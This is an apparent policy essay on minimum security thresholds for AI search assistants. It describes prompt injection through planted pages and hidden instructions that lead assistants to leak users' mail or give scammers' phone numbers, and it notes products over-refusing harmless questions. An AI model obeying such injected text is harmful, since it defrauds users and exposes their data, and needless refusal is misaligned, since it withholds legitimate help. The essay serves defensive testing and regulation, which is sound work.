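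Most tests of search products measure only the answer. *The Growing Importance of AI Evaluation in Addressing Security Risks*, an article from the UK security research centre CREST, reports the same imbalance across generative AI: 85.6% of evaluations examine what models can do, 5.3% examine human interaction and 9.1% examine effects on society. A threshold assembled from existing tests could therefore reduce bad answers without anyone knowing how much fraud it prevented.

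Janjeva and colleagues also proposed "red lines" for the most dangerous uses, such as nuclear command, to prevent AI from taking irreversible actions without direct human authorisation. Several interviewees doubted that red lines are useful elsewhere. One preferred evolving standards, because a line that nobody can defend in the long term may do more harm than good. The stakes in search are much lower than in nuclear command, but a bank transfer can also be irreversible, so a narrow rule requiring a person to authorise payments would be easy to defend.

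For autonomous agents in national security, the same researchers recommended human approval, a record of the agent's actions, warnings about its output, and a document describing the worst the agent could do. A search provider could write such a document with little effort. If its assistant could read mail and open web addresses during the same task, the provider would have to state that a hostile page might steal the user's mail, and a named manager would have to accept that risk.

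CETaS returned to evaluation in July 2024 with *Evaluating Malicious Generative AI Capabilities* (Janjeva, Mercer and colleagues, 2024), which covers malicious code, radicalisation and attack planning. The paper argues that evaluations should consider how ready attackers are to adopt a technology as well as what it can do. For search, this means that test attacks should be more sophisticated than the mostly crude ones found on the web so far.

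### Lessons from thresholds for AI-enabled cyber attacks

AI developers have already written thresholds for a different problem, the help a model could give someone attacking computer systems. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, reviews these thresholds but doesn't propose a single one of its own. It argues that a good threshold should be clear, based on evidence and usable in decisions, and that it should include numbers so that developers know when they are getting close to it.

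The developers' thresholds are little use for search. The AI company xAI, for example, defines a catastrophic event as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Search fraud would probably consist of many small losses, and even the alleged $1.3 million fraud by the man posing as a football player is far below $1 billion.

Jackson and colleagues found that many thresholds use words such as "meaningful" or "significant" without defining them, so a company can interpret them after seeing its results. They also found that others do not specify whether the attacker is a novice or an expert. A search threshold that required "reasonable resistance to manipulation" would have both faults.

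The review also criticises developers for comparing a new model only with earlier AI systems. If each version is slightly more dangerous than the last, an intolerable risk can come to seem normal. A search provider should instead compare its AI answers with an ordinary list of links to the same pages. Jackson and colleagues also warn against focusing on spectacular new threats and neglecting common techniques. In search, that would mean testing for elaborate prompt injections but not for false phone numbers.

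Their objection to strict yes-or-no limits is harder to apply. They want thresholds to reflect probabilities but also to trigger decisions, such as restricting a release, and a provider must eventually either release the product or hold it back. A threshold can do both if testers report a range for the attack success rate and the provider may release the product only when the whole range is below the limit.

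To estimate such probabilities, Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks. These are diagrams that represent each uncertain factor as a node and show how the factors influence each other. In a very simple version for search, suppose a product retrieves a false page for 20% of relevant queries, repeats its claim in 10% of those cases, and the user acts on the claim 30% of the time. The chance of harm per query is then

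$$0.20\times0.10\times0.30=0.6\%$$

If the provider finds in its records that the product retrieved the page, the estimate for that query rises to 3%. The provider can update one number without redoing the whole analysis, and can see which step is most worth improving. But attackers respond to defences. If the provider makes the model more sceptical, the attacker may publish more pages, and the 20% will no longer be correct.

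### A specimen threshold

The table illustrates a possible threshold for the three types of product, and its numbers are starting points for discussion. Each column adds to the requirements in the column to its left.

| | Reads only the public web | Also reads the user's data | Also acts for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required controls | Software checks links and images before the browser can load them. Each link shows where it leads and which page it came from. A query inside a link runs only after the user confirms it. | The process that reads web pages cannot open private data. Software passes on only the details needed for the task. The user approves each saved memory. | Software, and not the model, displays the recipient, price or permission for approval. The user sets a spending limit. |
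| Attack test and pass mark | 300 scenarios with false pages and up to 15 tries at each. The attacker succeeds in at most 21 scenarios. | 300 attempts to steal private data, using a model that obeys the attacker. None succeeds. | 300 attempts to cause an unapproved action, using the same obedient model. None succeeds. Of 300 volunteers, at most 21 approve a purchase that an attacker has altered. |
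| Limit on false positives | The product withholds at most 12 of 1,000 harmless pages. It wrongly refuses or warns about at most 12 of 1,000 harmless questions. | The controls prevent at most 8 of 300 ordinary tasks. | The controls prevent at most 8 of 300 legitimate actions. |
| Time to fix a reported flaw | 30 days, or 24 hours for a false payment or contact detail | 7 days | 2 days |
| Condition for switching off | The product fails a test or the provider misses a deadline. Links replace AI answers on the affected topics. | Someone steals a real user's data. The product stops using private data and web pages in the same task until the repair passes the test. | The product takes an unapproved action. The provider suspends all actions of that type until the repair passes the test. |

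A product that fails 10% of scenarios in the long run would have less than a 5% chance of passing the false-page test. Passing is therefore good evidence that the true failure rate is below 10% against attackers with the same skill and number of tries as those in the test. A product with a true failure rate of 5% would pass about 95% of the time. The scenarios must differ in their questions, pages and goals.

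Many current products would probably fail to meet a limit of 10%. In the shopping tests by Bi and colleagues, planted pages misled even Claude Opus 4.8 far more than 10% of the time, although nobody revised the pages after a failed attack. A limit of 1% might force providers to switch off the answers. It would be better to start with a limit that the best products can nearly reach and lower it on a published schedule.

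The false positive limits stop a provider from passing with a product that rejects everything. A product that resisted every attack but regularly rejected genuine software, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in a small test by Chen, Ren and colleagues, would fail on the harmless questions. The limit of 12 in 1,000 supports a claim that the false positive rate is below 2%, and the limit of 8 in 300 a claim that it is below 5%. The second limit is looser because separating mail from web pages makes some ordinary tasks harder.

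For private data and actions, the tester replaces the product's usual model with one that follows every planted instruction. This tests whether the software limits hold when an attacker controls the model, without requiring the tester to find wording that would fool the usual one. A single leak shows that the limits can be bypassed. But a clean result covers only the routes the tester tried, and a tester who hadn't thought of Bing's image search would have missed SearchLeak. The provider therefore also needs the written argument, including its assumptions about approved websites.

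The threshold includes a test with volunteers because an approval screen protects only people who understand it. Each volunteer would receive pretend money and a shopping task, and some of the purchases they were asked to approve would have the wrong seller or price. Without the test, a provider could meet the approval requirement with a screen that nearly everyone accepts without reading.

The repair deadline should run from the day the provider receives the report. Otherwise a provider could delay by rejecting the report, as OpenAI at first did with ChatGPhish. A 30-day limit counted from Permiso's first report would have expired on the day Permiso published its findings. A provider might fairly ask for the limit to start only when it has enough detail to reproduce the flaw. Counting from Permiso's fuller report would have given OpenAI two more days.

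The threshold also has to define when the provider must test again. Janjeva and colleagues noted after the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023 that developers had promised to test models before release, but that it was unclear whether this covered updates, such as the one that let ChatGPT process images and speech. For search, a new model, index or permission should trigger a full test. Smaller updates happen too often for this, so the provider could run a shorter test after each one and the full test every three months.

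Switching off should affect only the topic or feature at risk. Otherwise, attackers could shut down the whole service with a single successful attack. Google already shows AI Overviews more often for some topics than for others, so a partial switch-off should be feasible. The specimen also sets consequences for missing a deadline, so the provider cannot leave a known flaw in place until someone suffers a loss.

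### Stricter rules for some topics

Contact and payment details deserve the strictest rule, because one wrong digit can send the user to a criminal and the product can often check them. The threshold could allow the product to give a phone number or bank account only after finding it on the organisation's own website or in an official register. Otherwise, the product would withhold the number and link to the organisation. The pass mark could then be no false details in 300 scenarios, which supports a claim that the error rate is below 1%.

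Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) gives a reason to apply the rule to web addresses as well. In June, Netcraft asked four leading answer engines nearly 3,000 questions about brands' web pages, and some of the links they returned led to live sites controlled by attackers. The share of malicious results differed between engines. Netcraft sells services against online fraud, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Its 2025 research had mostly found unclaimed or parked domains that models had invented. The change matters for testing because a product that only checks whether a website exists would have rejected many of the invented addresses in 2025 but accepted the attackers' live sites in 2026.

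The chatbot could not confirm the insurer's claims number, so under this rule it would not give the number to the skier with a broken leg, even if it had found the right one. The skier would lose a few minutes looking for the policy card, which seems a reasonable tradeoff for avoiding fraud.

A threshold for health is harder to set because refusing to answer can also hurt people. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together may take them anyway if the product declines. Advice on treatments and doses could have a stricter limit of at most 8 successful attacks in 300 scenarios, which supports a claim that fewer than 5% of attacks succeed. The false positive limit should stay the same so that a provider cannot pass by telling everyone to see a doctor.

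For elections, a threshold should separate voting procedures from political claims. An election authority can confirm the date of the vote and the location of a polling station, so the rule for contact details can also cover these facts. No comparable authority can settle whether a party's tax plan would work, and using a filter to judge such claims would mean taking sides. The product could instead attribute each claim to its source and link to the party's own statement.

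Providers must also make repairs faster before a vote. Janjeva and colleagues describe how videos with AI-generated voices of politicians spread before Slovakia's election in September 2023, and warn that fact-checkers may have no time to respond to a campaign in the last hours. A 30-day limit would be useless then, so in the final week a provider could have four hours to correct a false voting date or withdraw AI answers on the subject.

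### Objections

Critics can argue that a numerical threshold is meaningless when attackers adapt. *Malicious Use of Generative AI*, from the US government's audit office, GAO, describes attacks that repeatedly revise a prompt and judge the result until the prompt works. It also reports that researchers claimed to have bypassed a new system's safeguards one day after its release. Nasr and colleagues broke defences that had seemed nearly perfect. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls clear thresholds for extreme cyber risks "inherently difficult" because the security landscape keeps changing.

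This objection is correct about any promise that a product is secure, but a number can still measure how much effort an attack takes. Laboratories rate safes by how many minutes they withstand a skilled person with specified tools, even though any safe can eventually be opened. Similarly, a search product can pass against an attacker with 15 tries and fail against one with 1,000. Failing is more informative than passing, since a product that a moderately skilled tester defeats in most scenarios is clearly weak. The software limits on private data and actions do not depend on the number, so they would still help if an attacker found a better wording.

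A second worry is that providers will do just enough to pass. This is more likely if the only published result is a pass, because customers could not see that one product was much better than another. Publishing scores would give providers a reason to keep improving, but it would also show attackers which product is weakest. A reasonable compromise is to publish scores after providers have had time to fix the weaknesses. A minimum would still help most where products are worst, and Rall and colleagues found very large differences between models. The pass marks also need a review date, so that an old limit does not stay in force merely because everyone can meet it.

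The effect on publishers is a more serious problem. AI Forensics' *Governing AI Search* treats some of the steps between the model and the finished answer as a form of moderation. A filter that withholds a page affects what the public can learn, even when the page remains on the web. Small publishers are at greater risk because a little-known shop has fewer signs of reputation than a large newspaper and may look more like a fraudster's new website.

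An overall false positive rate could conceal this. If large publishers wrote 90% of the test pages and the filter never blocked them, it could block 10% of the small publishers' pages and still average 1%. The tester should therefore use 1,000 pages from each group and apply the limit to each group separately. Publishers also need a way to appeal. Even then, a false positive rate of 2% would remove at least one source from about 15% of answers that draw on eight harmless sources. The rule for contact details also favours organisations in official registers, so the product should accept a small firm's own website after confirming who owns the site.

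Compliance could also strengthen the largest companies, because they can spread its cost over more users. At the $1.50 per 100 queries that Ou and colleagues reported for CREST-Search, trying 300 attack scenarios 15 times each would cost less than $70, but skilled testers and reviewers cost far more. If they cost a hypothetical $200,000 a year, a service with 100,000 users would pay $2 per user, while one with 2.5 billion users would pay less than a hundredth of a cent.

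Exempting small providers would solve the cost problem but leave their users exposed. In the spam tests by Chen, Hong and colleagues, the small search service Komo was more vulnerable than the average product. Reducing the cost would be better. A public body could maintain shared tests, and a company that licenses a model could reuse the supplier's evidence and test only what it has added. Small providers could also spend less under the specimen, because a product that never reads private data or acts for the user does not have to pass the tests for those features. The rules could still burden providers without making users safer. Educated Guesswork, a website that has published an introduction to AI security for policymakers, warns that effective measures are difficult to distinguish from useless or harmful ones. A trial with a few large and small providers would show the real costs before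 the threshold became compulsory.

Finally, providers may object that ordinary search engines never had to pass such a test. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of malicious domains among the sites cited by generative products was no higher than in ordinary Bing, and AI Forensics notes that AI search resembles a search engine in its architecture and goals. But as Ofcom points out, the new products generate the answers themselves, and an ordinary results page cannot follow a stranger's instructions to search someone's mailbox.

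The objection is strongest for products that read only the public web, where the harm may be similar to that of a misleading link. Researchers could settle this with a controlled experiment. They could give one group of volunteers an AI answer containing a false phone number and another group a list of links that includes a page with the same number, then count how many in each group choose it. If the two groups chose the false number equally often, regulators would have little reason to treat AI answers more strictly than links, though they might then ask whether ordinary search needs a minimum too.

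## Who can set a minimum, and who should?

A minimum security threshold has to bind a company that can fix the weakness, but a generative search product often depends on several companies. One may own the index, another the model and a third the product, while the pages it searches belong to publishers who have no contract with any of them.

### Who can fix which weakness

*From “Googling” to “Asking ChatGPT”* (Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul, 2025), the AI Forensics report on governing AI search, describes how Microsoft and OpenAI depended on each other. Microsoft's Copilot ran on an OpenAI model, and ChatGPT's search relied on Microsoft's Bing index. The table shows who can fix some of the weaknesses that attackers use.

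| Weakness | Who can repair it |
|---|---|
| A fake review site ranks highly | The owner of the index |
| The model follows instructions in a page | The model's developer, through training |
| The assistant can read mail while it reads a stranger's page | The provider |
| The browser loads an image before software has checked the answer | The provider |
| A forum post gives a false phone number | The forum's moderators or the owner of the index |
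| No reliable page gives the genuine number | The organisation whose number it is |

The provider can also make up for some of its suppliers' failures. It can filter the results it buys from an index owner and keep private data away from a model it cannot retrain. It is usually the only one of these companies the user deals with. A minimum should therefore apply to the provider first, and the provider would need contracts that require its suppliers to fix their parts.

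Bing's 2024 risk assessment describes a similar division of work. According to Çetin and colleagues, OpenAI attacked its own model to find weaknesses, and Microsoft's teams did the same with the application. But OpenAI still made most of the decisions about training, so a rule that bound only Microsoft could not directly require a better model.

An insurer can make the cheap repair in the last row of the table by publishing its claims number in plain text on its own website, which gives the search step a genuine page to find. Publishers have less control over what happens to their pages afterwards. In the European Parliament briefing *Search engines in times of Artificial Intelligence*, Negreiro reports that publishers complain they cannot keep their pages out of Google's overviews without also losing their place in ordinary results.

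### What EU law reaches

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, puts extra duties on search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Bing has had these duties since 2023, and Çetin and colleagues conclude that the duties cover the Copilot built into it. They make the same argument for AI Overviews, because these appear inside Google Search.

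ChatGPT joined this group on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* quotes the Commission's reasoning that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it answers prompts partly by searching the web. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold.

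It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the chat function does not always search the web, but argue that it may still count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must assess. The scope matters for security because an attacker who corrupts ChatGPT's memory through a web page can influence later conversations that involve no search.

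The DSA is more relevant to these attacks than its usual description as a law on illegal content suggests. Article 34 requires very large search engines to assess risks to fundamental rights, explicitly including the protection of personal data and of consumers. They must also examine how intentional manipulation of the service affects each risk. A scammer's phone number falls under illegal content, a stolen email under personal data, and a rigged insurance comparison arguably under consumer protection.

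However, Article 35 requires only "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against these risks, so a provider can argue about what is reasonable. The Commission could make this clearer by publishing guidelines on a specific risk, as it did for elections in 2024. Guidelines on generative search could include an attack test and a maximum success rate for attacks without any new law.

The DSA also provides some of the access that outside testers lack. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* lists a yearly outside audit and data access for vetted researchers among the duties. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that these researchers can request data to study systemic risks and judge whether OpenAI's measures against those risks are adequate. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, already uses this right to investigate whether Google's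 AI Overviews harm media pluralism. A security researcher could try to get retrieval records the same way, though a provider may resist sharing any that contain users' queries.

In March 2024, the Commission asked Bing, Google Search and six other services how they were dealing with the risks that generative AI poses to elections. It then asked Bing for internal documents and unpublished data about Copilot and Microsoft's image generator. Microsoft's answer is not public, and Çetin and colleagues knew of no formal investigation that followed. These requests show that the Commission can demand evidence that outsiders cannot get, but not what it would do if that evidence revealed a weakness.

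Fines for breaking the DSA can reach 6% of a company's global annual revenue. Search Engine Journal reports that the Commission had imposed €870 million in fines by the end of August 2026, including €550 million on the shopping site AliExpress. A search service with fewer than 45 million users is exempt from the extra duties, even if its answers are easier to manipulate.

### The AI Act's narrower security duties

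The EU's AI Act has explicit cybersecurity rules, but they mostly don't address generative search. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use or output, but ordinary web search is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against attacks and to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. This helps protect against theft of the model, but an attacker who publishes a false phone number for a search engine to pick up doesn't touch the model or its servers.

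Testing under Article 55 could include prompt injection if the developer considers it part of a systemic risk, meaning one serious enough to affect society as a whole. The voluntary code of practice that supports these duties gives developers little reason to treat false answers as such a risk. Çetin and colleagues note that the code mentions a model's tendency to produce misinformation but does not list misinformation as a systemic risk.

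The two laws also depend on each other. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a model inside a very large search engine is presumed to meet the Act's risk duties if the service complies with the DSA, unless a significant risk falls outside the DSA. If the search company's DSA assessment leaves prompt injection to the model's developer, and the developer relies on that assessment, both companies could leave the finished product untested. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*, a legal commentary, says more generally that the two sets of duties do not correspond neatly.

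A third law, the NIS2 Directive, requires online search engines, among other services, to manage cyber security risks and report significant incidents. It covers the security of networks and information systems, so it fits an assistant that leaks users' mail better than a working service that repeats a scammer's claim.

Çetin and colleagues want the Commission to close these gaps with guidance on how the DSA and the AI Act apply to AI search, including how responsibilities are divided between model developers and the companies that deploy their models. They also propose that providers disclose how their systems choose and cite sources, and that independent researchers receive data on usage and on how well safeguards work. ChatGPT's designation, which came after their report, settled one of their main complaints.

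The proposal on responsibility should take priority, because without it a provider can blame its supplier for a failed test. Disclosure needs more care, since describing exactly how a product selects sources would help attackers as well as researchers. Çetin and colleagues allow for this by exempting genuine security concerns. They are mainly concerned with information and democracy and do not propose a limit on successful attacks, so a provider could publish everything they ask for and still have a product that follows instructions in hidden text.

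Competition authorities have also been active, but for other reasons. Negreiro describes complaints that AI Overviews take readers and revenue from publishers, and reports that a UK case confirmed Google's strategic market status in search, including AI Overviews and AI Mode. A remedy for publishers might change which pages Google uses, but nothing in these complaints would require Google to stop a hostile page from misleading the model.

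### What UK law reaches

The UK's Online Safety Act covers search services as well as social media. Mondaq's *Chatbots and the UK's Online Safety Act* quotes a broad definition of a search engine as any service or functionality that lets users search more than one website or database.

Kanishka Narayan, a minister in the technology department, confirmed in November 2025 that this includes AI services that search live websites (Parallel Parliament's copy of the parliamentary record, *Artificial Intelligence: Safety*, 2025). He had been asked whether Ofcom, the regulator, had assured itself that generative search services had adequate systems for reports and complaints. Narayan listed the services' duties on illegal content and children and mentioned Ofcom's powers, but did not say whether Ofcom had checked.

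Ofcom has been more cautious about particular products. Its discussion paper on answer engines is not formal guidance, places no requirements on providers and does not determine whether any of them runs a regulated search service. MLex, a regulatory news service, reports that Ofcom official Mark Bunting described the approach as "case by case", with chatbots such as ChatGPT in a grey area. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it interacts only with the individual user, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography.

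A chatbot with web search is therefore probably within the Act, at least when it searches. But ChatGPT and similar products answer some queries from training alone, and the user may not notice when they do. In February 2026, the government announced a plan to extend the illegal-content duties to chatbots that the Act did not yet cover. Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* describes the plan as an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, which is now the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The plan concerned illegal content, so it would not have created a duty to resist prompt injection.

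The clearest official statement on manipulated answers is Baroness Lloyd of Effra's reply of 22 December 2025, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: Fraud* (2025). She said the government knew of reports that criminals were manipulating AI services to display scam customer service numbers. She noted that fraud is a priority offence under the Act, so companies must minimise it and act quickly when it appears.

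This brings the false claims number within the Act. A fake consumer group that praises an expensive but real insurance policy is a harder case, because the page may mislead people without amounting to fraud. Hidden instructions fit least well, because the Act is meant to protect people from content they might encounter, and white text that makes an assistant leak an email harms someone who never sees the text. Data protection law suits that kind of attack better.

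*The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026), reports that the duties on illegal content have applied since March 2025 and that the whole Act should be in operation by mid-2027. City AM's *Starmer closes chatbot loophole in Online Safety Act* puts the maximum fine at £18 million or 10% of global turnover, whichever is higher. Ofcom can also ask a court to make other companies withdraw their services from an offender or block access to it.

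Ofcom already writes technical rules for search engines. Its *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026) recommend that large general search services compare images with a database of known intimate images shared without consent. The provider has to balance the share of flagged images that are abusive against the share of abusive images that the software finds. It must review this balance at least every six months and keep a written record of its reasons.

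A rule on manipulated answers could have the same structure, with an attack success rate in place of the share of abusive images found. But the draft doesn't require a particular score on either measure, so Ofcom would have to go further to set a minimum. It may be willing to do so, as Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* reports that Ofcom is considering orders that would make certain services use specific technologies against illegal content, and plans to consult on them next year.

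### The United States and China

No US federal regulator has a duty to set security standards for search, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair under the FTC Act if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits.

The FTC has used this power against companies with poor data security, so a case over a search assistant that leaked users' email would resemble its earlier ones. A case over a false phone number would be newer, and the provider could argue that the user should have checked the number. The FTC works mainly by bringing cases against individual companies. Its decisions can discourage bad practice, but they don't give providers an acceptable attack success rate to meet before release.

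State laws on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, address much larger harms. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer could pass an audit against that definition even if its search product regularly sends people to scammers. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so no authority can use it to make a provider withdraw a feature.

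The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) leads enforcement of the country's rules on public generative AI services. It oversees the registration of services that can influence public opinion, and the authorities can order a provider to suspend a service that breaks the rules. Few Western regulators have both this much control before release and the power to stop a service afterwards. But the pass marks in China's national standard mainly concern prohibited content, not attacks on the model.

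### The case for self-regulation

Providers have good arguments for setting the minimum themselves. They see every query and every retrieved page, they know how their systems work, and they can fix a product for all its users at once, as Microsoft did after SearchLeak. Requiring a regulator to approve each fix would only delay it.

They can also argue that detailed rules become outdated. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) told the UK's competition authority that separate requirements for AI Overviews and ordinary search risked "freezing a dynamic and innovative process". It added that the UK would be making demands that other major markets do not. The submission dealt with publishers' control over their content, but providers could say the same about security. A rule that specified a particular filter would be of little use once attackers had learned to beat it.

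This is a good reason to regulate results and let providers choose their filters. It is a weaker reason to have no rule, because providers do not bear most of the losses. OpenAI also initially dismissed the ChatGPhish report, which shows how a company's own judgement can delay a repair.

AI Forensics' research on elections illustrates how much voluntary safeguards can vary. Çetin and colleagues report that before the 2024 European Parliament elections, Gemini refused about 98% of election questions and ChatGPT hardly any. Copilot refused 90% of questions in English but only 28% in German. Three months later, its English rate had dropped to about 30%, without a public explanation. Refusing to answer is not the same as resisting an attack, and the lower rate may have been better for users. But someone relying on the safeguard in March could not have known whether it would still be there in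 June.

Providers can also influence which rules apply to them. Çetin and colleagues suggest that Google may have kept Gemini on a separate website as a regulatory strategy, because the DSA's duties clearly apply once AI answers appear in the main search page. They offer no internal evidence of Google's motive, and a separate website may simply have been easier to build. Whatever the motive, a minimum that depended on what a product does would remove the incentive to separate products to avoid regulation.

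### Who should do which part

The table compares the candidates. The ratings are judgements based on the powers and evidence described so far.

| Candidate | Expertise | Access to the product | Independence from providers | Speed | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Providers | Best on their own products | Full | None | Hours to weeks | Over their own products and, by contract, suppliers |
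| Standards bodies | Broad, partly from industry | None of their own | Moderate | Often years | None, unless a law or contract requires the standard |
| Search and online-safety regulators | Strong on content, less tested on injection | They can demand it | High | Months | Fines and orders |
| Cyber security agencies | Strong on data theft, less so on ranking | Mostly by agreement | High | Days for a warning | Usually little over search answers |
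| AI institutes | Strong on testing models | Mostly by agreement | High, if providers do not control the results | Weeks to months | None |
| Independent auditors | Varies | By contract or law | Weaker if the provider chooses and pays them | Weeks to months | None |

No candidate does well on every criterion. The bodies with the most technical knowledge mostly lack the power to demand access, while the regulators that have this power know more about illegal content than about attacks on models. Giving the whole job to a new agency would avoid disputes over responsibility, but the agency would need years to acquire powers and staff that other bodies already have.

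It makes more sense for the regulator to set the maximum attack success rate and the limit on false positives, and for engineers to measure both rates. The limits determine how much fraud the public has to accept and how many honest publishers are left out of answers, and engineers have no special authority to decide what is tolerable. The regulator would be the Commission in the EU and Ofcom in the UK. The United States would need either a new law or an existing agency with a clearer mandate.

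Cyber security agencies and AI institutes should maintain the attack tests and add new methods as they appear. They may be able to do this without publishing every detail. The UK AI Security Institute already does related research with industry, and CCIA's submission cites the institute's study of data poisoning with the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic. Such cooperation gives an institute access to expertise it could not hire. It is also a reason to publish who helped design each test, since a provider should not help design a test that will be used to assess its own product.

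Standards bodies could define how to count attempts and successes, so that regulators in different countries could accept the same test report even if they set different limits. This would address much of CCIA's objection to rules that apply only in the UK.

Independent auditors should run the tests. Under the DSA, the provider pays for its yearly audit and chooses the auditor, subject to rules on independence. An auditor who hopes for the same contract next year has a reason to be lenient. The regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors from an approved list and charging the provider.

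The attack tests should stay out of the legal text, because an attacker can rewrite a web page in minutes and the law takes too long to change. Even a code of practice takes time to amend. After a consultation, Ofcom's draft rule on intimate images has to lie before Parliament for 40 days, and it takes effect 21 days after Ofcom issues it. The code could require providers to pass the current version of a named test, which the technical bodies could update without returning to Parliament.

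Giving a regulator influence over the sources of AI answers also endangers free expression. A government could use a rule against manipulation to suppress criticism, and China's standard already combines security with control of political speech. The regulator should therefore set and publish numerical limits, but have no say in which individual pages a product may cite. Publishers who lose their place in AI answers should be able to appeal to someone outside the government.

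### One false number under this arrangement

Suppose the UK had adopted this division of work, and a chatbot gave the skier with the broken leg a scammer's phone number. The skier read out a card number, and the scammer took £3,000.

The skier's bank probably hears of it first. Under the new arrangement, the bank asks where the customer found the number and sends the answer to the chatbot's provider through a shared reporting channel. The provider then has 24 hours to act, which is the specimen threshold's limit for false contact details.

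The provider blocks the number in every answer, because the scammer has published it on three sites and deleting one page would leave the others. It checks its retrieval records for earlier answers that contained the number. If it finds 300, it can warn the users who were signed in. The provider also tells the insurer, the owner of the index, Ofcom and other search providers.

Ofcom assigns an auditor, who receives the retrieval records and repeats the test for contact details. Suppose the auditor finds that the product accepted a phone number whenever three websites listed it, although the threshold required confirmation from the organisation's own website or an official register. The provider then has to correct that rule, the owner of the index has to deal with the three sites, and the insurer could help by publishing its real number.

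If the provider misses the deadline or fails the new test, Ofcom orders it to replace phone numbers in answers about insurance with links to insurers' websites. Ofcom's existing powers are poorly suited to such an urgent order. It can require specific steps after an investigation, but that takes time, and a court order blocking the whole chatbot would cut off millions of users because of one bad rule. In the EU, the Commission is better placed because the DSA lets it order interim measures in urgent cases where a suspected breach could seriously harm users.

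The skier has a good chance of getting the money back, though not from the provider. UK banks normally have to refund card payments that the customer did not authorise. If the scammer had persuaded the skier to make a bank transfer within the UK, the banks would usually have to split the cost of reimbursing up to £85,000. Ofcom cannot help with compensation because, as Woodhouse notes, it does not resolve individual complaints. The skier could sue the provider, but would have to prove it was at fault, mostly with records that the provider holds.

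EU law is only slightly more helpful. The DSA lets users seek compensation for losses caused by a provider's breach of its duties. The EU's Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product but does not cover purely financial losses such as this one.

Making the provider pay for every false number would compensate victims, but it might lead providers to stop giving out phone numbers, including correct ones. A narrower rule would make the provider pay only for losses that result from its failure to meet the threshold. Suppose ten customers lose £3,000 each before the 24-hour deadline, and five more lose the same amount after it because the provider did nothing. If the provider had followed the required checks, the banks would bear the first £30,000, as they do now, and recover the other £15,000 from the provider. If it had skipped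 the checks, it would owe the full £45,000. The provider could claim part of what it owed from the index owner if their contract made the index owner responsible for removing the sites.

The arrangement would change if a hidden instruction had made the assistant send the skier's email to an attacker. The theft would be a data breach, which UK law already requires companies to report to the data protection regulator within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. In a workplace product such as Copilot, the employer normally must report the breach, and the provider must tell the employer about it. The data protection regulator would then be the right body to enforce the switch-off condition in the specimen threshold, with help from the cyber security agency.
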